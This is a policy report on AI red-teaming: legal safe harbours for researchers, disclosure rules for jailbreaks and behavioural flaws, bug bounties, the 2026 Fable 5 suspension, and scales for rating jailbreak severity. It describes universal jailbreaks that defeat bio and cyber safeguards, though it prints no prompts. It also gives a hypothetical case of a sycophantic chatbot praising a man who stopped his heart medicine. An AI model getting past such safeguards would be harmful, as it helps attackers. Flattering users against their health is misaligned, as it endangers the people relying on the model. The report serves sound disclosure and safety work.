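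HackerOne, which already offered a standard safe harbour for ordinary security research, made the most direct attempt to fill this gap. In January 2026, it launched a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor that companies using its platform can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). These companies commit to treating good-faith AI research as authorised, taking no legal action, granting limited exemptions from restrictive terms and supporting researchers if third parties bring claims. According to HackerOne's guidance, the new safe harbour covers tests of model behaviour, unintended outputs, safety bypasses and robustness, so it fits what AI researchers do much better than a promise about security flaws.

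Adopting the safe harbour doesn't widen a programme's scope, so a tester still has to keep to the systems the company lists. It mainly offers legal protection, and the announcement doesn't promise that a company will leave researchers' accounts open. It also covers only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. If the online shop with a chatbot built on Claude adopted it, the shop would promise not to sue, but Anthropic could still suspend a tester who jailbroke the underlying model.

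HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour by default for new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Companies that opt in get a badge on their programme page, so a tester can check before she starts. The launch announcement doesn't name any company that has adopted the AI version. It lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has opted in.

### Protection in Europe

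The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) offers something close to both safe harbours, but only to a small group of testers. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories that make the most advanced models promise to give independent external evaluators free access for monitoring after release, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or publishing findings.

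In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' data, put public safety at significant risk or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure. Longpre and colleagues asked researchers to accept similar conditions. The main difference is that, under the code, the developer sets the criteria and selects the evaluators. An academic with an ordinary ChatGPT account does not benefit from the code unless OpenAI accepts her application.

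British testers have less legal protection than American ones. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly access a program or data without authorisation, and Parliament passed it without a defence for research in the public interest. The courts have read it more broadly than the Supreme Court reads the CFAA. In 1999 the House of Lords held that an American Express employee's access was unauthorised when she opened customers' accounts that her computer let her open, because she had permission to open only those assigned to her. A British prosecutor could therefore argue more easily than an American one that a customer with a valid login broke the law by using it in a forbidden way.

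Security professionals have campaigned for years for a legal defence. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at one for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, as long as they meet certain safeguards. Such a defence would protect researchers more than the American charging policy does, because they could rely on it in court. But if Parliament limits it to security vulnerabilities, it may not cover someone who tests a chatbot for bias or harmful advice.

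### Whether attackers could claim good faith

Developers have reason to worry that attackers would use a safe harbour as cover, as the person who hacked the Mexican government did with a supposed bug bounty. Longpre and colleagues answer that a safe harbour should depend on what people do, which the company or a court can judge afterwards. Under that test, claiming to be working on a bug bounty would not protect the hacker.

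That is a good answer for the legal safe harbour, which doesn't help an attacker during the attack. It doesn't switch off a classifier, make the model more likely to comply or stop the company from closing his account. It matters only once the company has identified him and wants to sue, and by then the company should have some evidence of what he did.

The technical safe harbour is riskier because an attacker can keep using a suspicious account if staff leave it open while they check who owns it. Longpre and colleagues' plan therefore lets a company suspend an unregistered account at once, and a registered one if concerns remain after a review. The safe harbour is thus closer to a promise of a fair and quick appeal than of uninterrupted access. A company should also keep watching registered accounts, in case someone steals a researcher's access key.

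A dishonest researcher, such as one who reports three jailbreaks and sells a fourth, is harder to catch than an outright criminal because everything the company sees looks like good-faith research. The company will discover the sale only if the fourth jailbreak turns up elsewhere. But developers already accept this risk when they run bug bounties, so it isn't a strong reason to refuse a safe harbour. Longpre and colleagues concede that better evidence is needed on the trade-off between more research and more misuse, and that they haven't fully dealt with the counterarguments.

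Honest researchers also have to guess beforehand how a company's lawyers or a court will later judge their conduct. The Justice Department's definition requires that someone test "solely" for good-faith purposes, but an academic also wants a publication, and a consultant wants clients. The definition also requires a method designed to avoid any harm, but people can disagree about whether a researcher should have stopped at the first dangerous sentence or the third.

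Some academics have asked a court in advance whether their research would be legal, but the case took nearly four years, which is longer than most AI models stay on sale. The group wanted to test websites for discrimination, partly by creating false accounts, and challenged the CFAA in 2016. In *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), the US District Court for the District of Columbia let one of their claims go ahead. In 2020 the court concluded that merely breaking a consumer website's terms wasn't a crime under the act, and dismissed the case because their plans were therefore lawful.

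Under HackerOne's guidance, a company shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith, and it can't remove protection retroactively. HackerOne states both principles for security research rather than for AI. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to common best practice, but researchers haven't agreed on what that is for AI safety testing.

The guidance also advises researchers to ask before running borderline tests. That is sensible, but it means they again need permission in cases where a company may have the most reason to refuse. Developers could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a list of tests that are always acceptable and answering questions about other tests within a fixed time. The list could begin with tests that bypass no safeguard, because allowing these would give an attacker almost no help.

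## How a discovered weakness should be disclosed

A tester who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell first and how long to wait before telling everyone else. The widely accepted practice in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which the developer learns of the flaw first and the public later. Anthropic and OpenAI also take private reports, but when they pay for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon, they keep the findings secret for as long as they choose.

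### The custom in software

Suppose a researcher discovers that a malicious file can take over any computer that opens it in a popular PDF reader. She writes privately to the company that makes the reader and explains how to reproduce the attack. They agree on an embargo, often of a few months, during which neither publishes the details. The company sends its customers a patch, and then the researcher publishes her findings under her own name. If the company does nothing, she publishes anyway when the embargo ends.

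The embargo gives customers time to install the patch before attackers learn of the flaw. The deadline matters just as much, because without one the company could leave the flaw unrepaired for years. Anthropic sets such deadlines when it finds flaws in other people's software. It normally aims to publish the details within 30 days if the flaw is critical or high-severity, and within 45 days otherwise.

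Flaws in shared code are harder to handle, because the researcher may not know which products contain it. She can report the flaw to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated disclosures since 1988. It contacts the vendors, arranges an embargo and publishes an advisory once they have fixes. As AI Frontiers points out, no single vendor can then suppress the finding indefinitely. The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC coordinates cases through an online platform called VINCE. CERT/CC can also issue a CVE number, a public identifier that ensures everyone is referring to the same flaw.

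### Why AI flaws fit the custom badly

A software patch usually removes the faulty code, but a developer that learns of a jailbreak more often trains a classifier to recognise it, and a reworded version may still get through. Models also behave somewhat randomly, so it is hard to tell whether a fix has worked. A jailbreak that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row even if the developer has changed nothing. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel therefore recommend that reports include how often the bad output appears.

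A commercial AI model is easier to fix in one respect, because it runs on the developer's machines and a new classifier protects every user at once without anyone installing it. Anthropic had one ready for Fable 5 within three weeks of the government's order. An embargo of several months is hard to justify if the developer can act that fast.

The same flaw often affects several developers. If a jailbreak works on four companies' models and the researcher tells only one, the other three stay exposed. They are in even more danger if she publishes after the first company fixes its model. Other businesses build products on these models, often without telling the public which model they use, so a researcher may be unable to identify everyone who needs to know.

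After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't update or recall the copies that other people have. An embargo is much less useful for these models, because publishing a working jailbreak on day 60 puts those copies at nearly the same risk as publishing it on day one. Private notice still helps companies that host the model for others, since they can add their own classifier.

Finally, whether an AI system's behaviour counts as a flaw is often a matter of judgement. Everyone agrees that a PDF file shouldn't take over a computer, but people disagree about how readily a chatbot should agree with its user. If the developer says the behaviour is intentional, it won't fix it, and the researcher has little reason to wait before publishing.

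### How Transluce divides flaws

Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026 that deals with these differences by treating two classes of flaw separately. AEF-1, the standard for outside evaluators, requires adopters to publish a disclosure policy.

Transluce defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible flaw that is widely considered undesirable, that attackers could use to do concrete harm in the near future, and that has a specific, feasible technical fix. This includes ordinary security holes and a small minority of weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer about these first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce usually publishes within 60 days, unless the developer is working in good faith on a fix and both sides agree to wait longer.

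Behavioural flaws include flattery, manipulation, hate speech and poor handling of users' mental health. Transluce decides case by case whether to disclose them and whether to warn the developer first. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during an embargo, and whether secrecy in the meantime would help or harm the public.

The policy has five exceptions. Transluce may withhold information that would do more harm than good, such as details that would help someone make a weapon, and it may remove personal information. It may also withhold some of its attack prompts, because a developer that has seen them all can block those exact prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. Transluce needs unseen prompts to check whether the fix works.

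A fourth exception covers binding agreements. When Transluce promises secrecy in return for special access, as in its pilot at OpenAI, it keeps the promise and tries to follow the spirit of its policy. The 60-day limit may therefore not apply to the evaluations in which Transluce can see the most.

The fifth exception is for hostile developers. Transluce may give no advance notice to a company that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives companies a reason to behave well, because they value early warning. But if the flaw is dangerous, the lack of warning also harms customers and the public, who aren't responsible for the company's conduct. Transluce would do better to use this exception only for behavioural flaws. A tester who fears reprisals can still warn the company through CERT/CC, which accepts anonymous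 reports.

### Two flaws under the policy

Suppose that on 1 March a Transluce researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets a company's chatbot to answer most questions about growing dangerous pathogens. This counts as a security vulnerability because people agree that it is bad, a terrorist could use it, and the company can probably train a classifier to stop it. Transluce sends the company an explanation and some working examples. It also tests a second company's model, finds the same weakness, and may alert that company.

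By mid-April the first company says it has fixed the problem. Transluce tries the prompts it held back, and nearly all of them fail. On 30 April, 60 days after its warning, Transluce publishes a report with the model's name, a general description of the weakness and the time the repair took. The report leaves out the prompts and everything the chatbot wrote about pathogens.

If most of the held-back prompts still work in mid-April, Transluce can agree to more time, provided the company is really trying to fix the weakness. If the company has stopped answering emails, Transluce can publish on 30 April, but the exception for harmful information still lets it withhold the method. Readers would then learn that the chatbot is unsafe, but not how to misuse it.

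The policy is less clear if the model's weights are public. No fix can reach the copies people have already downloaded, so the jailbreak arguably fails the third condition and isn't a security vulnerability, even though the policy lists universal jailbreaks as an example of one. In practice this may not matter much, because Transluce names open-weight models as a case where it may withhold details.

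Now suppose the researcher finds sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A man says he has stopped taking his heart medicine because he feels fine, and the chatbot congratulates him. This is a behavioural flaw, so Transluce has to weigh the three factors. Developers know how to reduce sycophancy but not how to eliminate it, and retraining a model may take longer than any reasonable embargo. An attacker gains almost nothing by learning that a chatbot flatters people, but a patient choosing between chatbots would want to know. Transluce should therefore publish quickly, perhaps after giving the company a few days to point out mistakes.

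If the flattery began with last week's update, however, the company could restore the old version within hours, so the first two factors would favour warning it. The warning period should still be short, because people are relying on the chatbot's advice in the meantime.

Some behavioural flaws call for much more secrecy. Transluce includes the sexual grooming of minors in this class, and a report naming the model most likely to help with it could guide abusers to that model as well as warn parents. Always publishing behavioural flaws at once would be a mistake in this case, which is a good argument for leaving room for judgement. But developers then can't predict what Transluce will do, and its dependence on them for access could sway its judgement.

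### Where a researcher can report a jailbreak

Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounties for universal jailbreaks that defeat their safeguards against biological weapons.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for each new jailbreak. Researchers must apply, and those Anthropic accepts get free access to a version of its latest model, along with a set of harmful biological questions that they must get it to answer. They must also sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they are in it, but they need Anthropic's express consent to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". Anthropic may publish what they submit and use it indefinitely.

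In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its biological bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Researchers in the programme sign a non-disclosure agreement, as did those in the earlier round for GPT-5.5. Those earlier researchers had to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer five biological questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* places all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications" from that round under the agreement.

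Anthropic handles hacking jailbreaks much more openly, through the HackerOne programme it launched for Fable 5 after the government suspended the model. According to AI Frontiers, the programme accepts reports from anyone, pays nothing and requires no secrecy agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other companies.

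| Programme | Who can take part | Top reward | What a researcher may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological risks | Applicants it accepts | $35,000 | No jailbreaks without consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI, biological risks | Applicants it accepts | $50,000 | Nothing covered by the non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, hacking with Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Findings, once the timing is agreed |

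The AI Frontiers article on these programmes is not neutral. One author, Rich Barton-Cooper, looks for jailbreaks himself. The other, Adam Gleave, runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and could expect work from the independent body that the article proposes. Still, the article's description of the two biological bounties matches the companies' own terms. Its account of the hacking programme is plausible because Anthropic's ordinary security bounty has similar rules on publication.

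They overstate one point when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving weapons. The rules of that security bounty, which Anthropic last revised in May 2026, exclude jailbreaks but give an email address for them, and anyone can write to it without applying. This address is a poor substitute for a proper programme, because Anthropic's promise to acknowledge reports within three business days is part of a policy that excludes jailbreaks.

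Even under that bounty, Anthropic controls when a weakness is disclosed. The company says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to get its written permission before disclosing anything. It refers them to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines but sets no deadline of its own for replying. These terms give Anthropic more leeway than it gives the makers of other software, who get 30 or 45 days.

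Two other large developers, Meta and xAI, leave jailbreaks out of their disclosure programmes altogether, according to AI Frontiers. xAI directs reports about its models to the email address from which Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply.

The bounty criteria that Google (2023) published covered a hidden prompt injection that changes a victim's account. They excluded a jailbreak in the user's own session because Google's AI products already had a separate channel for reporting bad content. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that a later bounty devoted to AI also excludes jailbreaks, though Google still encourages people to report them. AI Frontiers quotes Google as saying that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

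This argument is reasonable for most bad outputs. A bounty works best when each payment leads to a specific fix, and Google could pay for thousands of odd or offensive replies without getting closer to a solution. A report made inside the product can also send the conversation to the people who train the model.

Google's reporting tools work badly for a universal jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that they could either give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or file a legal complaint. Neither option let them describe a method that works across many conversations, and the thumbs-down brought no acknowledgement. They also dispute that every fix takes years. Google's old distinction between a victim's account and the user's own session is also weak, because someone who gets a weapon recipe in his own session may soon use it to harm others.

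### A common form and a coordinator

In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors proposed a disclosure system for all AI developers. It would have a standard flaw report, bounties that cover safety as well as security, and a central body called the Disclosure Coordination Center. Each report would list the system, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. The center would send the report to everyone the flaw affects, including companies that build on the model. Myers, writing for Stanford HAI, reported that the team was in talks with partners about a pilot.

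Some of the same people then built a tool for reporting AI flaws. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first compared 12 existing ways to report them. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, and only three allowed anonymous reports. Only two asked whether the researcher had already made the flaw public or was about to, although the people who receive reports said they need to know this to decide what is urgent.

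FLARE-AI is a free online form for reporting any kind of flaw in any AI system. Users first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form sends them to the proper authorities. Otherwise, they fill in at least six fields and get a report that other organisations' software can read. They can download the report or choose who should receive it, and FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy that thieves could steal.

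CERT/CC is one of the recipients. Its staff review reports submitted through VINCE and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the developers and with companies that use their models. A jailbreak can therefore go through the same process as a flaw in a PDF reader. But CERT/CC's reporting form covers vulnerabilities, so a researcher reporting a case of sycophancy may still have no coordinator.

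*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes the tool, at its release in July 2026, as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Its makers have left it to future research to measure whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. For now, a researcher should probably use the tool to write her report, then check for herself that the developer received it.

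Developers also exchange information with each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. According to the Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026, members have shared collections of jailbreaks, and the Forum plans to try sharing with non-member companies. The update gives no figures for the number of exchanges. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass researchers' reports to competitors. Both accounts could be true, since the Forum's exchanges are confidential and a company can share its own discoveries without forwarding anyone else's.

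AI Frontiers proposes an independent clearing house that would go further than FLARE-AI. It would vet the people who submit jailbreaks, grade their findings, notify every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time, and pay rewards from a developer-supported fund. After the embargo it would help researchers publish, and it would release statistics on how long each developer takes to fix its models.

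Telling more people increases the risk of a leak. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking a jailbreak during the embargo, the chance that at least one of them does is about 18% with ten recipients and 45% with thirty. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a coordinator shouldn't send a working method to everyone on its list. It could first ask developers to run a test for the vulnerability, then give the full method only to those whose models fail.

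### What secrecy protects

Companies have good reasons for some of their secrecy. Anthropic's questions about biology are dangerous in themselves, and its test would be less useful if they leaked. A working jailbreak is most useful to criminals before the developer has fixed it, so Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a technique a lower score for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Some secrecy may be justified even after the fix, because a variation may still work or another company's model may have the same weakness.

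But those reasons apply to the method, and the biological bounties cover much more than that. A report contains several kinds of information, which differ in how much they would help an attacker:

| Information | Use to an attacker | Use to the public |
|---|---|---|
| What the model wrote about weapons | High | Almost none |
| The exact prompts | High while they work | Lets researchers check the claim |
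| The general type of technique | Some | Helps other developers defend their models |
| That a jailbreak worked on a named model | Slight, as a sign that searching may pay off | Helps customers and governments judge the model |
| How long the developer took to fix it | Almost none after the fix | Shows how seriously the developer takes reports |

An agreement that covered only the first two rows would prevent most of the harm publication could do. Under a similar proposal in AI Frontiers, researchers would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They could also inform governments and other affected developers at any time.

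Under Anthropic's present terms, a researcher who wins a biological bounty and then finds that her method also works on Gemini needs Anthropic's permission to warn Google. If she had found a hacking jailbreak in Fable 5, she could have told Google without permission. It is strange that the stricter rule applies to the more dangerous subject, since Gemini's users and everyone else would benefit from the warning. Anthropic could pass the jailbreak on through the Forum, but outsiders would not know whether it had.

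AI Frontiers attributes the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure, since the company needed to win back confidence after the suspension. That may be right, though Anthropic could answer that a biological weapon might kill far more people than a cyberattack and that the human body can't be patched like software. Those are good reasons to keep the method secret for longer, but they don't explain why a researcher can never say without permission that last year's model had a serious weakness.

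Requiring permanent secrecy can also reduce the number of reports. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell an organisation about its own mistakes, especially when they may not get paid. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, one user of the forum Hacker News wrote that the work suited his interests but that signing was a lot to ask. AI Frontiers says many people who find jailbreaks post them on X, which gives criminals the method before the developer has fixed anything. It's unclear from a few online comments how many capable researchers stay away, but a company could find out by offering narrower terms.

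Legal risk gives companies a less respectable reason to prefer silence. AI Frontiers cites legal scholars who warned that a developer might avoid documenting its models' dangers because the records could later help someone prove negligence. It might ignore a researcher's email for the same reason. This could easily backfire, since the researcher has a copy of the email and a court may judge a company that ignored a warning more harshly than one that acted on it. Silence is even riskier if the researcher reports through CERT/CC, because an independent body then knows when the company received the report.

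Researchers can also abuse publication, by exaggerating a minor jailbreak to get attention or publishing early out of anger about a rejected claim. Under the fixed embargo, a researcher has to wait, but the company can't make her wait forever. It would help if companies said plainly that she may name a publication date in her first message. Anthropic's security policy requires reports to be "unconditional" and forbids threats to disclose irresponsibly, and OpenAI also wants reports of security incidents "shared unconditionally". Both companies probably mean to stop extortion, but a nervous researcher could think they forbid deadlines as well.

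Keeping a flaw secret protects the company most and the public least when the flaw is in how the system behaves. If a chatbot flatters sick people or gives teenagers bad advice, criminals have no use for the details, and people keep trusting the chatbot for as long as the problem stays secret. A developer may fairly ask for a few days to check the findings, but a researcher shouldn't wait 60 days to publish them.

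## How the severity of a jailbreak is rated

How fast a developer should fix a reported jailbreak, and whether a government should step in, depends on how dangerous the jailbreak is. In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because it considered a jailbreak dangerous, while Anthropic thought the finding was minor. They had no common scale for rating severity. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have each since proposed one.

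### The Fable 5 suspension

The researchers who got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and write one exploit worked for Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* relays reports that Amazon told Anthropic first. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says Amazon then called administration officials, as did at least five other companies. It isn't clear why Amazon ran the tests. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites a Politico source who suggested the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

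| Date in 2026 (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon calls administration officials |
| 12 June, 1pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to an Anthropic source |
| 12 June, 5:21pm | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
| 12 June, about 10pm | Users lose access |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
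| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |

Some accounts say the episode lasted 18 days and others 19, because the government lifted the controls after 18 days and Anthropic restored Fable 5 a day later. Willison (2026) ran a script to detect when access ended, and it logged the time as 9:59pm.

The order applied even to citizens of allied countries and to Anthropic's foreign employees. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model.

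The White House and Anthropic give different accounts of the hours before the order. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5*, White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An official told Axios that the talks went on for hours. Anthropic's source said the government mentioned a national security threat but gave no details. Both accounts could be true if officials demanded a fix without explaining exactly what worried them.

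### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic argues that the jailbreak gave the researchers only what they could have got elsewhere. It described the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known. It later tested eight other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, and all of them could match Fable 5's exploit code.

Anthropic ran those tests itself, but it has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions defenders normally ask. She thought the government's response was far out of proportion. Anthropic had given her the report, but she said the company wasn't paying her, according to an account that Willison quotes. According to the appraisal he reproduces, a developer also can't remove this ability without making a model worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic's repair partly supports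 this, since the new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one.

Officials seem to have worried more about the model than about what the researchers had got from it. One told Axios that no other company's model was a threat to national security, because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, even a small hole in Fable 5's safeguards is serious because of what the model can do. Three days after the release, nobody could be sure that Amazon had found everything its method would unlock. Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but The Executive Brief notes that the evidence is unclear.

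Anthropic has the better argument about what Amazon's researchers obtained. It also said on 30 June that the technique exposed none of Mythos's special abilities, which, if true, would answer the government's worry. But its 12 June statement covered only the results Anthropic had seen, and officials had to decide that day. They could reasonably have asked for a short pause while somebody tested what else the technique could do. It's harder to justify an order that cut off hundreds of millions of people for nearly three weeks.

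### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic outlined a scale for scoring jailbreaks on the day the government lifted the controls, and published a fuller draft in early July. It is developing the scale with several partners, including Amazon. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* traces the idea to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

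Developers need to rate the severity of jailbreaks because they will never eliminate them all, and some may be harmless. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt.

Anthropic calls its draft the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. A rater scores four things:

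| Score | What it measures | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing new | Expert-level results, or a big help to experts |
| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks it works on | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little work turns it into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
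| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of it | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using language models. Suppose a simple prompt makes a model list fifty possible flaws in a program, of which three are real. The prompt is easy to use, but only an expert can pick out the real flaws, so Anthropic would give the jailbreak a lower score for capability gain.

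The rater adds the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding the scores makes sense on such a scale if each point multiplies the danger. If every point tripled the danger, a jailbreak with two points for capability gain and one for breadth would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as dangerous as one with no points.

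On that reading, a score of zero multiplies the danger by one instead of removing it. A famous jailbreak that anyone could use would therefore get a high total even if it gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic avoids this with a rule that if capability gain is zero, the rater stops and records CJS-0.

Anthropic lets raters raise the calculated level when the formula seems to understate the danger, but not lower it. They might raise it if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak, if the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with another one, or if it has produced something dangerous in its own right. For example, a narrow, unreliable technique might have revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

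Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a standard database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

Anthropic says it will use the scale to decide how fast to respond. For the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, it promises to start deploying temporary defences as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

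### How the same jailbreak can fall to zero

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's machines.

If somebody had jailbroken a model into finding Log4Shell that month, the jailbreak would have been very valuable to attackers, assuming, as Anthropic does, that no other tool could have found the flaw then. The same jailbreak today would give an attacker nothing, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. Its rating therefore falls to CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

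The Amazon case should work the same way. If eight other models could produce the exploit code, and several could find the vulnerabilities, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Anthropic has an interest in this result, since its own scale would have settled the dispute in its favour. But four days before Anthropic published its outline, CNAS, a think tank with no model to defend, had proposed that raters consider whether the abilities a jailbreak unlocks are available elsewhere.

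Rating jailbreaks against a moving baseline of what is already available can still hide a growing danger. FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. If one leading model is easy to jailbreak and raters treat everything it can do as available to anyone, a jailbreak of a better-protected model scores only for what that model can do beyond the weak one. This fairly measures what one more jailbreak adds, but every developer could then cite a competitor's weak safeguards as a reason not to hurry, even though the public would be safer if they all fixed their models.

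### What the Frontier Model Forum changed

The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Kumari explains that the Forum wants developers to use a common method for measuring attempts to get past their cybersecurity safeguards. The Forum set 21 December as the deadline for comments and advised people not to rely on the framework before then.

According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum scores each of four components from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. A rater adds the four scores for a final rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware found the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write it.

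| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Top score for capability gain | 4: expert-level results or a big help to experts, with severe consequences | 3: about what the model could do with no safeguards |
| Zero capability gain | Scoring stops at CJS-0 | The developer deals with the jailbreak under its ordinary policies |
| Capability gain above zero | Counts as one of four scores in the sum | Also limits how high or low the rating can go |
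| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

The limit on the final rating is the most useful change. For example, one hypothetical jailbreak might be widely available online and let any novice launch a slightly better version of an attack that criminals already sell. Another might take an expert weeks to find and steer, but unlock nearly everything a very capable model can do.

| Component | Famous nuisance | Expert's jailbreak |
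|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 2 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 6 |

Adding up the scores ranks the nuisance jailbreak above the more serious one. Under Anthropic's draft, a rater who noticed this could raise the serious jailbreak's rating but couldn't lower the nuisance's. The Forum uses capability gain to set both a minimum and a maximum rating, which should keep the nuisance from reaching the top of the scale however well known it becomes.

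The Forum's definition of a top score is less clear than Anthropic's. If a jailbreak removes every safeguard from a weak model, the attacker gets everything the model can do, which suggests a 3, but nothing that better tools don't already provide, which suggests a 0. The score should be 0, since the Forum's purpose is to find jailbreaks that add to what attackers already have. It would be better to state this in the final version.

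Both scales also leave out how much a jailbreak helps defenders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that firms must weigh such benefits because many cyber abilities are useful to both attackers and defenders. In the Amazon case, blocking the technique mostly hindered programmers with ordinary bugs to fix. A developer therefore needs to estimate how much a fix would hinder legitimate users, in addition to using a severity score to judge how much the jailbreak could hurt people.

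### 0DIN's measure of reach

0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models that Mozilla launched, had already built a numerical score before the Fable 5 dispute. It explains in 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* that CVSS gave security researchers a common language and that jailbreaks need one too. Its formula is:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × retargetability + 0.30 × fidelity)

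The first two terms are the shares of tested companies and tested models that the jailbreak works on. Retargetability is the share of forbidden subjects that someone can adapt the jailbreak to. Fidelity measures how much of the prohibited content the models produce.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a worked example of a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, adapts to 2 of 3 subjects and has an average fidelity of 80%. The jailbreak's score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.20 + 0.24), or 6.95 out of 10.

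This is a good way to measure how far a technique spreads, and a researcher can also use it to work out how many companies to warn. But it doesn't account for what attackers could already do, so a jailbreak that exposed Log4Shell would get the same score today as in 2021.

The formula can also rank a serious jailbreak low. Suppose one works perfectly on a single model, the most dangerous in the world, but can't be adapted to any subject other than how to attack a power grid. 0DIN sets retargetability to zero in such cases, so with the same 5 vendors and 10 models the score is 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0 + 0.30), or 3.65. That is little more than half the score in 0DIN's example.

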